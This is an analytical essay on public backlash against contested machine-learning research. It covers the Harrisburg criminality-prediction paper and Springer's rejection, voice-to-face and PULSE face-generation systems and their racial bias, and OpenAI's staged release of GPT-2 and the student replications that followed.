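In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced a paper called *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*. According to the press release, the software worked "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias" and would help the police prevent crime. One of the researchers, Jonathan Korn, was a doctoral student and former New York police officer.

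People on Twitter ridiculed the claims. The university deleted its tweet and, shortly afterwards, the release, according to Vice's *University Deletes Press Release Promising 'Bias-Free' Criminal Detecting Algorithm*. Nathaniel Ashby, another of the researchers, told Vice that they had taken it down until they could write one that addressed "the concerns raised". This is the best-documented effect of backlash among the three cases, because the deletion came quickly and a researcher gave the criticism as the reason. But only the publicity changed. In June, the technology news site VentureBeat described a "new" press release identical to the first, and Ashby would not answer its questions about what had changed in the paper.

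The university said that it supported academic freedom but that its staff's research did not necessarily reflect its views, according to MyJoyOnline's *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias*. Stanford, by contrast, had defended Kosinski's work.

On 22 June a new group, the Coalition for Critical Technology, sent an open letter to Springer Nature, which was due to publish the conference's proceedings. Five researchers from MIT, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, McGill University and the AI Now Institute wrote the letter. ArnoldIT's *Professional Publishers* (2020), a blog post that quotes MIT Technology Review's report, lists its three demands: that Springer withdraw its offer to publish the study, that it condemn the use of statistical techniques to predict criminality and admit its part in encouraging such research, and that all scientific publishers commit to not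 publishing similar papers.

The number of signatures rose quickly. Early press reports counted 500 and then 600, Vice's *Over 1,000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime* came next, and MyJoyOnline reported 1,700. Most signatories had probably not read the paper. The university and a co-author refused to give MIT Technology Review a copy for *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020), and the system's design had not been made public.

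### Did the letter stop the paper?

On 23 June Springer said on Twitter that it would not publish the article. It told MIT Technology Review that it had rejected the paper after peer review, although the announcement had looked like a concession to the letter. On 25 June it sent VentureBeat a statement with dates.

| 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early May | Harrisburg University issues its press release, then deletes it after ridicule on Twitter |
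| Week of 8 June | IBM, Microsoft and Amazon each end or partly suspend their face recognition products |
| 16 June | The editor of the book series decides to reject the paper |
| 22 June | Springer officially tells the authors; the Coalition sends its letter |
| 23 June | Springer says on Twitter that it will not publish |
| 25 June | Springer states that it never accepted the paper |

If these dates are right, the letter did not cause the rejection, because the editor had decided six days earlier. The outcry in May could have influenced the decision, since it was more than a month old by then and anyone who looked up the paper online would have come across it. The decision also came a week after the technology companies pulled back, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Or the referees may have disliked the paper itself, since a claim of "no racial bias" invites obvious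 questions. Springer keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors mattered.

The dates come from Springer, which was facing public criticism and had an interest in describing the rejection as routine. Its claim that "at no time was this accepted" is hard to reconcile with the university's announcement that Springer would publish the paper. In the same statement, Springer said the editor had rejected the "final paper", so perhaps the conference had approved an earlier version and the university took that for acceptance.

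The letter almost certainly caused the public announcement, because publishers do not normally announce rejections. It may also have hurried the message to the authors, which went out the same day, though the timing could be a coincidence.

### Arrests are not crimes

The Coalition's main argument was about data, and it would apply to a much better paper than Harrisburg's. Researchers have no list of everyone who commits crimes, so they use records of arrests, convictions or imprisonment. These also depend on "who police choose to arrest, how judges choose to rule", as the Coalition wrote in a passage that Vice quoted. In the United States, police and judges treat Black people more harshly than white people in similar situations. A classifier trained on the records will therefore learn whom the system punishes. The Coalition argued that better methods cannot fix this because the category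 of criminality "itself is racially biased", in a line of its letter that Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality* quotes.

Suppose that two districts have 1,000 men each, and that 100 men in each commit a crime. The police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 50 of its offenders, but they arrest only 10 in the second. A classifier that has learned only which district a man comes from then flags every man from the first.

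- It flags 50 of the 60 arrested men (83%) and 950 of the 1,940 others (49%), so it seems to have found something.
- It flags 100 of the 200 offenders and 900 of the 1,800 law-abiding men, which is exactly half of each, so it knows nothing about crime.

Testing the classifier on new mugshots would not expose the mistake, because the same patrols produced them.

Wu and Zhang had run into a version of this problem even though their subjects were all Chinese men and so did not differ in race. About half of the non-criminals had university degrees, and the authors had no information on the criminals' social class. The Calling Bullshit teachers added that the algorithm might have learned what makes a face "convictable", since studies suggest that juries are harsher on unattractive defendants.

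Bowyer and colleagues argued that no algorithm can ever predict criminality from faces. They imagined photos of one man before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release, and asked which photos deserve the label "criminal", since nothing in his face changes at any of these points. They also noted that the label depends on the law, so the same marijuana user may be a criminal in one American state but not in another.

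This is a good argument against the idea that a face reveals guilt. It is weaker against a statistical correlation, which could exist without anyone's face changing. Poverty, for example, might affect both how people look and how often the police arrest them. Bowyer and colleagues themselves cite a Cornell University study in which people shown photos from a single source did slightly better than chance at guessing who had a conviction. A faint correlation may well exist, but it would still be useless for picking out criminals, for the reason Wu and Zhang gave when they calculated their 4.4%.

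### Should publishers refuse a whole topic?

The Coalition's third demand covered future papers. Chelsea Barabas, who co-wrote the letter, told MIT Technology Review that race science keeps coming back "because publishers publish it". The legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2018) had already written in a column that researchers must decide whether to improve this kind of facial inference or shun it, and that some research programmes are best not pursued.

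The objection is that a publisher should judge each paper individually. "Similar papers" is a vague category, and a strict reading would cover some of the most useful work on the subject. Bowyer and colleagues trained a "criminal" classifier to discredit such classifiers. The ban could also cover the Cornell study, whose author warned against using its results in criminal justice, and a study of whether judges punish people for their looks. Wu and Zhang raised a broader objection in 2017, asking whether scientists should give up knowledge "for any shade of populism" and arguing that machine learning could also detect and correct human prejudice.

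On the other hand, judging papers individually had just failed. Referees had approved Hashemi and Hall's paper despite a basic flaw, and the journal that published it belongs to the company the Coalition was petitioning.

Bowyer and colleagues proposed a rule short of a ban. Journals would reject any paper that uses machine learning to label images if the images for one label come entirely from different sources than the images for another. They based the rule on an earlier problem in computer vision. Researchers had built software to recognise parents and children from pairs of photos, but others noticed that the photos in each related pair came from the same original picture, so comparing colours worked better than several of the published methods.

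The rule is easy to apply and would have stopped the papers by Wu and Zhang and by Hashemi and Hall. It would not catch the error in the example of the two districts, where all the photos could come from one identity-card office and the labels would still reflect police patrols. To catch that, referees would also need to ask whether an arrest or conviction can stand for what a paper claims to predict. For a paper on "criminality", the answer will nearly always be no. Together, the two checks would achieve most of what the Coalition wanted and leave room for research on prejudice.

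### Papers since the letter

Springer's statements in June 2020 dealt with only the first demand. The company acknowledged "the concern regarding this paper" but did not condemn the method or promise anything about later papers, and the signatories told MIT Technology Review that they would keep pressing. That November, *Nature*, which belongs to the same company, ran an editorial on the ethics of facial recognition research. The Living Library's extract from it, *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning*, calls criminality a "scientifically and ethically dubious" way of classifying faces. This is close to the condemnation the Coalition had asked for, but an editorial does not bind the company's other journals.

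Other researchers carried on, and the flaw in the data survived with them.

| Paper | Photos labelled criminal | Photos labelled non-criminal | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Zhang, 2016 | Police files and wanted notices | Portraits from the web | 89.5% accuracy |
| Hashemi and Hall, 2020 | NIST mugshots | Five face collections | 97% accuracy |
| Goel and colleagues, 2022 | Nine sources, mainly a mugshot website | Two face collections | AUC of 0.99 |
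| Alshahrani and colleagues, 2024 | Illinois prison photos | A separate face collection | 93% accuracy |

Goel, Sulaiman and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Transformers are Universal Image Classifiers*, adapted the language model GPT-2 to sort about 20,000 faces into criminal and non-criminal. They cropped the photos to an oval and converted them to greyscale. They believed that using many websites would reduce bias, but no website supplied photos for both groups. The model still reached an AUC of 0.98 when the photos were encrypted so that a person could not recognise them. The researchers thought this would be useful to police forces that want to share sensitive photos, but it could equally mean that the model was not using facial features.

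Their summary of earlier research describes teaching machines to match human first impressions, in nearly the same words Wu and Zhang used in their reply to critics. The reframing had entered the literature as an ordinary description of the project, without the admissions that accompanied it in the reply.

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection* (2024), Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues at Umm Al-Qura University in Saudi Arabia tested image classifiers on separate parts of the face, such as the nose and the mouth. They had clearly absorbed some of the criticism, because they warn in the abstract that a network may pick up false associations and that social class or ethnicity can affect both faces and crime figures. Their remedy was to train on smaller pieces of the face, which does not address where the photos came from. They also cite Bowyer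 and colleagues as having demonstrated the potential of systems that detect criminal tendencies, the opposite of what that paper argues. They describe Hashemi and Hall's results without mentioning the retraction, although the title in their reference list begins with "RETRACTED ARTICLE". The journal received the manuscript on 5 May 2024 and published it in that month's issue.

These papers show that the Coalition's third demand failed, at least as a commitment by all publishers. They are also evidence of displacement, since the work continued with new authors, on a preprint server and in a journal outside the dispute. It is harder to say whether the outcry reduced the number of such papers, because nobody has counted them before and after 2020. Critics still use the older papers as warnings. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) discusses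 Wu and Zhang's classifier and Hashemi and Hall's in a history that goes back to Babylonian face-reading.

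## Face-generation papers: voices turned into faces, and PULSE

The "gaydar" and criminality papers used photos to label people as gay or criminal. In 2019 and 2020, critics also attacked programs that generate faces. Two of these programs start from a recording of someone's voice, and a third, PULSE, starts from a blurred photo. The programs have to give each face a sex, an age and a skin colour, and they often get these wrong.

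### How Speech2Face draws a speaker

In *Speech2Face*, Oh, Dekel and colleagues (2019) asked how much one can infer about a person's looks from the way they speak.

1. It takes up to six seconds of speech and converts it into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment.
2. A neural network turns the spectrogram into 4,096 numbers that describe a face. It learned to do this from 1.7 million clips of people talking on YouTube. For each clip, VGG-Face, the network behind the Stanford "faceprints", computed the numbers from a video frame of the speaker, and the new network learned to predict them from the sound alone.
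3. Another network draws a face from the numbers, looking straight ahead with a neutral expression.

Oh and colleagues tested the drawings with Face++, a commercial program that estimates age, sex and ethnicity from a picture. It assigned the same sex to the drawing and the real speaker 94% of the time. Its ethnicity labels for the drawing and the speaker matched well for people it classed as white or Asian, but less well for those it classed as Black or Indian, who were rarer in the training videos.

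The team also reported failures. The system generated two different faces for an Asian man who spoke the same sentence in English and in Chinese, and it sometimes generated female faces for high-pitched male voices, such as boys'. The apparent link between voice and face is therefore partly a link between language and face. PetaPixel's *This AI Can Make an Eerily Accurate Portrait Using Only Your Voice* (2022) quotes the photographer Thomas Smith, who compared the system to a "racist uncle" who thinks he can tell people's ethnicity from how they sound.

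### An ethics note that came before the criticism

In the preprint of 23 May 2019, Oh and colleagues included an ethics section right after the introduction. They wrote that the program draws average-looking faces and cannot recover anyone's identity, that YouTube speakers do not represent the world's population, and that anyone who wants to use the method should first make sure that the training data represents the intended users. The version in the proceedings of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference held that June, contains the same figures for facial measurements but goes straight from the introduction to related work. Oh and colleagues may have written the ethics section after sending the conference its final copy, or cut it for space. Either way, the section appeared with the preprint, so it was not a response to backlash.

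The note's assurance about privacy is true of the drawings, but another of the team's tests weakens it, because a voice narrowed the search for its speaker even though it did not identify them. The team used the numbers predicted from six seconds of speech to rank 5,000 photos by similarity. The speaker's own photo came in the top ten 46% of the time, against a stated 10% by chance. (Chance would put it in the top ten of 5,000 only 0.2% of the time, so the paper may mean the top tenth of the list.)

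The note also did not mention consent. Nick Sullivan, head of cryptography at the internet company Cloudflare, found that the paper used his face and voice as an example. Gizmodo reported that the law did not require his permission because the videos were public, but Sullivan thought it would have been polite to ask. Journalists did pass on the note's warnings. Three years later, PetaPixel quoted them at length under a headline that called the portraits "eerily accurate".

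### The NeurIPS paper and the charge of transphobia

Wen, Singh and Raj of Carnegie Mellon University took on the same task in *Reconstructing faces from voices* (2019). They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generated pictures, a second checked whether they looked like real photos, and a third checked whether they matched the speaker's identity. The data covered 1,225 people, and the generated pictures were only 64 pixels wide. The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper for December 2019. The first reviewer wrote that the idea "strains belief" but called the paper "thought-provoking" (NeurIPS reviews, *Face Reconstruction from Voice using Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2019).

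The criticism on Twitter was much harsher. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Google and a trans woman, called the work transphobic and said that this line of research should not exist. Matthew Hutson covered the dispute in The New Yorker in February 2021. Touretzky (2021) recommended the article as "well-researched" in *Who Should Stop Unethical AI?*, a message to an AI mailing list that borrows the article's title. Hanna gave Hutson four objections.

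- The paper's opening sentence lists gender among a person's "biophysical parameters", but gender is an identity.
- The system would probably work less well for trans people than for others.
- It could then harm trans people by showing them with the wrong face, for example on a wanted notice.
- The police or others could use it for surveillance.

Hanna described the sentence's wording accurately. The paper also supports the surveillance complaint, since Wen and colleagues describe their method as suited to "a voice-forensic setting". The prediction about trans people is plausible, given Speech2Face's results on high-pitched male voices, but Hanna offered no measurements. Some other critics wrongly claimed that a voice reveals nothing about its speaker's looks.

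Rita Singh, one of the paper's senior authors, replied that thousands of papers in many fields divide their results by gender. After Hutson showed her a tweet whose writer asked readers to imagine the program giving them exactly the face they would not want, she said she could see why this was disturbing. She added that the pictures were low-resolution and showed people as male or female, not as transgender, but this does little to reassure someone whose picture shows the wrong sex.

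The paper stayed in the conference's proceedings. Katherine Heller, who co-chaired diversity and inclusion at NeurIPS that year, could not recall comparable pushback on ethics. In 2020 the conference began requiring papers to include a statement on their broader impact, but Iason Gabriel, who led its ethics review, did not think any single paper had been the tipping point. Research on the topic also continued. *Speech Fusion to Face* (2020), posted about six months after the outcry, builds on both systems and describes the task as "an emerging topic".

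### How PULSE sharpens a blurred face

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) addressed super-resolution, which means making a sharp image from a blurred one. If the input is 16 pixels square and the output 1,024 pixels square, each input pixel has to account for 4,096 output pixels, so a vast number of different faces would shrink to the same input. Earlier programs aimed for the smallest average error, which in effect blends all those faces into a smooth blur.

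The Duke University team looked for one realistic face that fits. They used StyleGAN, a network that NVIDIA had trained on face photos from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of numbers, z, into a face, G(z), so PULSE searches for a list that produces a fitting face.

1. Start with a random z and generate the face G(z).
2. Shrink that face to the size of the blurred photo.
3. Measure the difference between the shrunken face and the blurred photo, ‖DS(G(z)) − I‖, where DS is the shrinking and I the blurred photo.
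4. Adjust z a little to reduce the difference, and repeat, 100 times in all.

PULSE accepts the face if the difference ends up below a small threshold. The whole search takes about five seconds.

The search also has to stay among lists that StyleGAN can handle, because unusual ones give distorted pictures. StyleGAN learned from lists of 512 random numbers, nearly all of which lie at a distance of about √512, or roughly 22.6, from zero. PULSE therefore moves z back to that distance after each adjustment.

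PULSE has only the blurred photo to work from, so it never compares the face it generates with the original person's. It can return a stranger's face and still succeed at the task it was designed for. The researchers later added a model card, a standard summary of a model's uses and limits, which describes the results as "imaginary faces of people who do not exist".

### Why Obama came back white

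Menon and colleagues posted the PULSE preprint in March 2020. On 19 June a Twitter user called Bomze shared a demo that let anyone try it, and the next day another user posted an image showing that PULSE had turned a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into a white man's face. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* also describes PULSE turning Muhammad Ali white and giving Samuel L. Jackson blond hair. The Obama image appeared during the protests over George Floyd's killing, two days before the Coalition for Critical Technology sent its letter to Springer.

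A few hundred coloured squares do not settle a person's race. A dark-skinned face in bright light and a light-skinned face in shadow can shrink to much the same squares, so the outcome depends heavily on which faces StyleGAN tends to produce. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis of its output by Joni Salminen's team, which classed 72.6% of the faces as white and 10.1% as Black. Suppose that a pixelated photo of a Black man is three times as likely to fit a Black face as a white one. If PULSE picked at random among the faces that fit, leaving other groups aside, the chance of a white face would be

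72.6 / (72.6 + 3 × 10.1) ≈ 71%.

The factor of three is invented, and the search is not exactly a random draw, though it starts from a random point and accepts any face that fits the photo. The example shows how PULSE could return a white face even when the evidence in the photo favors a face that isn't white.

The team had missed the problem because it tested PULSE on CelebA HQ, a set of celebrity photos. Sachit Menon told The Register, in a report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, that 90% of the people in the set were white. He is Indian, and when the team tried PULSE on him, it often made him look white.

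### LeCun and Gebru

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, responded to the Obama picture on Twitter. He wrote that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased, and that the same program trained on photos from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was tired of this framing. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) quotes her as writing, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

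LeCun said he had been talking only about PULSE. Later tests by Menon and colleagues mostly support his claim about PULSE. Searching at different distances from zero and from many random starting points didn't seem to matter, and they concluded that StyleGAN itself was the main source of the bias.

But StyleGAN's output depends on more than its training photos. GANs can neglect rarer kinds of image in their training data, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the imbalance worse. Engineers can also correct a trained generator without new photos so that it produces, for example, equal numbers of men and women. The statistician Kareem Carr similarly said that changing the algorithm and changing the data would both help, in the replies collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The training data also doesn't explain why the team chose a test set that hid the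 failure.

They also disagreed about who is responsible. LeCun argued that bias matters far more in a deployed product than in an academic paper, and that engineers need to be more careful about data than researchers do. PULSE is a poor example for that argument because someone outside the project had turned the research code into a public tool.

The argument turned to tone on 22 June, when LeCun posted a 17-tweet thread that listed several sources of bias besides data and ended by urging people to discuss such questions in a "non-emotional and rational manner". Many readers thought he was lecturing Gebru, a Black woman, on her own subject and telling her to control her feelings, while others thought he was arguing in good faith and being mobbed for it. Gebru replied that she had better things to do.

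On 25 June LeCun wrote that he admired Gebru's work and was sorry that the way he had communicated "became the story". She did not accept this as owning up to what he had done. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, also apologised. On 28 June LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter and asked everyone to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics.

The best-known person hurt by the PULSE backlash had not worked on PULSE, and NVIDIA, which had built the generator, attracted far less anger. But the quarrel brought Gebru's argument a larger audience. VentureBeat reported that CVPR's organisers called her conference tutorial on bias "required viewing for us all".

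### What changed in PULSE

Synced reported by 30 June that the Duke team had updated its paper, and a version dated 20 July contains the new material.

| Part of the work | After the outcry |
|---|---|
| Paper, main text | New section on bias, with tests of four possible causes; a sentence on "significant limitations" |
| Paper, appendix | New model card |
| Paper, abstract | No mention of bias |
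| Search method | No change described |
| Code | Now reports "no image found" when the search fails |
| Code's web page | A note on bias, later shortened |

The new section in PULSE is almost entirely reframing, and the backlash caused it. The researchers promised the section in a public note that began by saying they had "noticed a lot of concern". In the section, they wrote only that "we noticed some bias" in photos outside the test set, and did not mention Obama or Twitter.

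The change to the code was small but useful, because the first release gave no warning when it failed to find a matching face. Some of the pictures people shared in June may have come from failed searches.

### Who needed the new text?

The text added to the PULSE paper is useful to other researchers. The section on bias rules out some explanations for it. The model card includes a warning that the celebrity photos are mostly of white people and a recommendation to use FairFace, a more balanced test set. Gebru, one of the critics, had helped develop the model card format.

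Other parts of the model card look more like protection for the authors. It describes the face version as intended "purely as an art project", but the paper's introduction still presents sharper images as useful in medicine and astronomy, and mentions photo and video restoration for faces. The card also states that PULSE demonstrates that face recognition from blurred images is impossible. PULSE shows that one blurred photo fits many faces, but a blurred photo can still rule people out, which may be enough to identify someone if the police have only three suspects.

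At least one publication misread the new PULSE figures. Menon and colleagues ran PULSE on 100 FairFace photos from each group and reported how often it found a face that matched the blurred photo. The rate ranged from 79.2% for Black people to 90.2% for Latino people, and was 83.4% for white people. The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reported these rates as accuracy "with respect to race" after training on more diverse data. The team had not retrained anything, and the rates do not measure whether the generated face was of the right race. A white face generated from a blurred photo of Obama would count as a success if it matched that photo when shrunk.

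Most people who try a program read its web page, not the paper's appendix. Copies of the page made by other GitHub users preserve three versions. One, titled *PULSE*, has no warning. In another, the authors write that PULSE produces white faces "much more frequently than faces of people of color" and that they have contacted NVIDIA. The third, from after the paper's revision, drops that admission and refers readers to the paper's new section and the model card. Anyone who read only that version would learn that people had raised concerns about bias, but not that the program tends to produce white faces.

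## GPT-2 and the staged release of language models

Critics attacked PULSE because its authors had released it without noticing its faults. The year before, OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory in San Francisco, had caused an outcry by holding back its language model GPT-2.

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages. Given a few opening lines, it could continue in the same style for several paragraphs. But OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that a good passage usually took a few tries, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

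### Four releases in nine months

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Biologists and computer security experts had long debated when to withhold dangerous findings, and OpenAI expected that AI researchers would eventually need to have the same debate.

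OpenAI then released larger versions in steps, a practice called staged release. The table gives each version's number of parameters (weights) and its size relative to the full model.

| 2019 | Parameters | What came with it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (8%) | Technical paper, code for generating text | Give researchers a model to experiment with, and the field time for a debate |
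| May | 355 million (23%) | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data | Help others study bias and the detection of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million (50%) | A report, a standard legal agreement for sharing models | Let OpenAI watch how people used the model before it decided on the largest |
| November | 1.5 billion (100%) | An updated report, a program for detecting GPT-2's text | Give developers of later models a complete example of a staged release |

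OpenAI first put the smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million, so older articles use those figures.

Larger models tend to write more coherently, so OpenAI hoped to learn from each version what to expect from the next. Four institutions also studied the larger versions before their public release. Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect its output statistically.

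### What the critics objected to

Critics on Twitter and in the press mainly accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. OpenAI had shown its results to journalists in advance, under an embargo. In a tweet quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, the language researcher Matt Gardner complained that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". The early press access supports the accusation but doesn't establish a motive, and OpenAI's wording was milder than the coverage, which included the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

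The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of risks, and that without the model, independent researchers could not find out whether the risks were real or look for remedies. Outsiders could not fully verify the benchmark scores either. The same objection applies today when labs announce results from unreleased models, though less so for mathematical proofs, which readers can check themselves.

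Other critics thought that secrecy would favour rich laboratories. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, director of machine learning research at Nvidia, told OpenAI researchers in a live discussion that it would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious groups from rebuilding the model. EFF worried about the example this set, since private labs already have commercial reasons to keep data and code to themselves and the expectation of openness is one of the few pressures on them to publish.

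Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, made a longer case for release in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He argued that secrecy is the right response to some dangers but not others. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, but a doctored photograph fools fewer people once everyone has heard of Photoshop. By this argument, the best defence against machine-written text is to let the public see what it looks like. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showcase sample, a story about unicorns in the Andes, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He later added a correction because he had linked to the wrong page of unedited samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories.

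*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, countered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument also applies only to deception. Spam does much of its damage through volume, and sceptical readers still have to sort through it.

OpenAI had described its approach as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw and publishing the details once the company has had time to fix it. EFF pointed out that nobody could issue a fix for fake news and that OpenAI had set no date for a full release. The term was a poor fit, as EFF argued, but the case for openness is also weaker when nobody can fix the problem. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders largely because somebody can then repair it. *The Offense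 Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which compares the two fields, concludes that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security.

### The defence: a trial run

OpenAI's staff defended the decision as a way to start a discussion. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, replied to critics on Twitter that there were good questions about how to assess such risks and who should do it. His colleagues Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said they were not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones.

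People who worked on AI policy were more receptive than machine learning researchers, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. They welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if the model was not especially risky. In October 2019 Lawfare, a website about law and national security, presented the release as one model of responsible publication. It argued that sharing GPT-2 with trusted partners had reduced the advantage that secrecy gives large institutions. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, set out the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), but wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

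If OpenAI staged GPT-2's release as practice for more dangerous models, the decision could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless, just as a fire drill is useful without a fire. The main harm of the press coverage was that people who saw the decision as a stunt, whatever OpenAI intended, may ignore later warnings.

### Did the outcry change the plan?

In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it announced the staged release and the partnerships, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. Both moved OpenAI closer to what the critics wanted. EFF had asked for academics to have full access, and OpenAI gave access to four institutions. Zhang had asked for a firm release date. OpenAI never set one, but it did begin to publish larger models.

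Criticism probably contributed to this change. But Askell and Brundage had mentioned a possible partnership programme within about a week of the first announcement, and one of OpenAI's stated reasons in May was that many others could already train a model like the one it was releasing. The outcry may therefore have sped up the change without being its main cause.

OpenAI also changed how it described its first decision. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) presented the February release as the first step of a staged process, though OpenAI had announced no such process at the time.

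### Students rebuild the model

OpenAI knew that others could rebuild GPT-2 and hoped to limit how many would do so at first. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, tried to rebuild it within months. Google gave him free computing through a research programme, and he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the rest of the work. In an 11,000-word essay, he announced that he would release his copy on 1 July and invited readers to change his mind.

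Clark and two colleagues at OpenAI talked to Leahy for an hour but did not fully convince him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, convinced him in another conversation. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong named after Leahy's announcement, quotes his reasons. He stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2, but wrote that researchers "shouldn't have to fear repercussions or ridicule for delaying release" for safety's sake.

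Leahy's copy performed worse than even the smallest GPT-2, although CSET's article describes it as a successful replication. Commenters on LessWrong noted that he gave up little by keeping it private, and one called the gesture purely symbolic. In *Addendum*, a note to his announcement, Leahy replied that even a weak model might help someone build a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message. The affair was still informal governance, but it worked through private argument instead of public attack.

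Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had no experience with language models, released their own replication of GPT-2 after OpenAI's partial release in August but before the full one. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted the code of Grover, the fake-news generator, and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from links on Reddit. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000. Their model had the same number of parameters as the full GPT-2 and predicted words about as well on most tests. They argued that withholding it would achieve little because so many others could build one, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

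Gokaslan and Cohen had also tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers about technical details, without success, while OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost immediately. Nobody can know whether a similar conversation would have changed Gokaslan and Cohen's minds. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading their dataset almost 500,000 times a month four years later. This resembles displacement, except that OpenAI's secrecy, rather than criticism, caused it.

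OpenAI reported in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August 2019, that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers followed OpenAI's example despite the ridicule. Hugging Face kept its large model private, the makers of Grover at first held back their larger versions, and AI21 Labs released only a small model. But Hagendorff noted that free websites were meanwhile offering anyone the kind of text generator that the labs were trying to restrict. OpenAI also reported in August that nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, but the Brown students did so before November.

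### What OpenAI found

OpenAI explained its reasons for the full release in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. One was a survey in which its partners at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last step up in size had added only 0.19, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little risk. That is reasonable given that the 774-million version was already public, but the scores don't show that either model was safe.

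An earlier Cornell study had found that 72% of people in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked the GPT-2 articles from a larger set, as a propagandist would, so the result is weak evidence of how credible the model's unselected articles were.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. As with the "gaydar" and criminality classifiers, that is much less useful than it seems if the target is rare. If 1% of the posts on a forum are machine-written and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human writing, only 16% of the flagged posts are machine-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, about 91% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. OpenAI published the detector anyway, while acknowledging that it could help people evade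 detection.

The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Yet OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model. It had watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found some talk of misuse, but the people involved knew little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to the media attention that followed the first announcement. If so, publicity about the danger had attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about.

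Critics could take the lack of observed misuse as proof that GPT-2 had never been dangerous, while OpenAI could credit the delay, which gave people time to prepare. Nobody can test either explanation without knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. OpenAI was also judging its own decision, and it admitted that it could not observe skilled groups such as state agencies.

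### What researchers thought

People who post about a controversy may not represent their field. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML in September and October 2019, between OpenAI's last two GPT-2 releases. Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least some questions.

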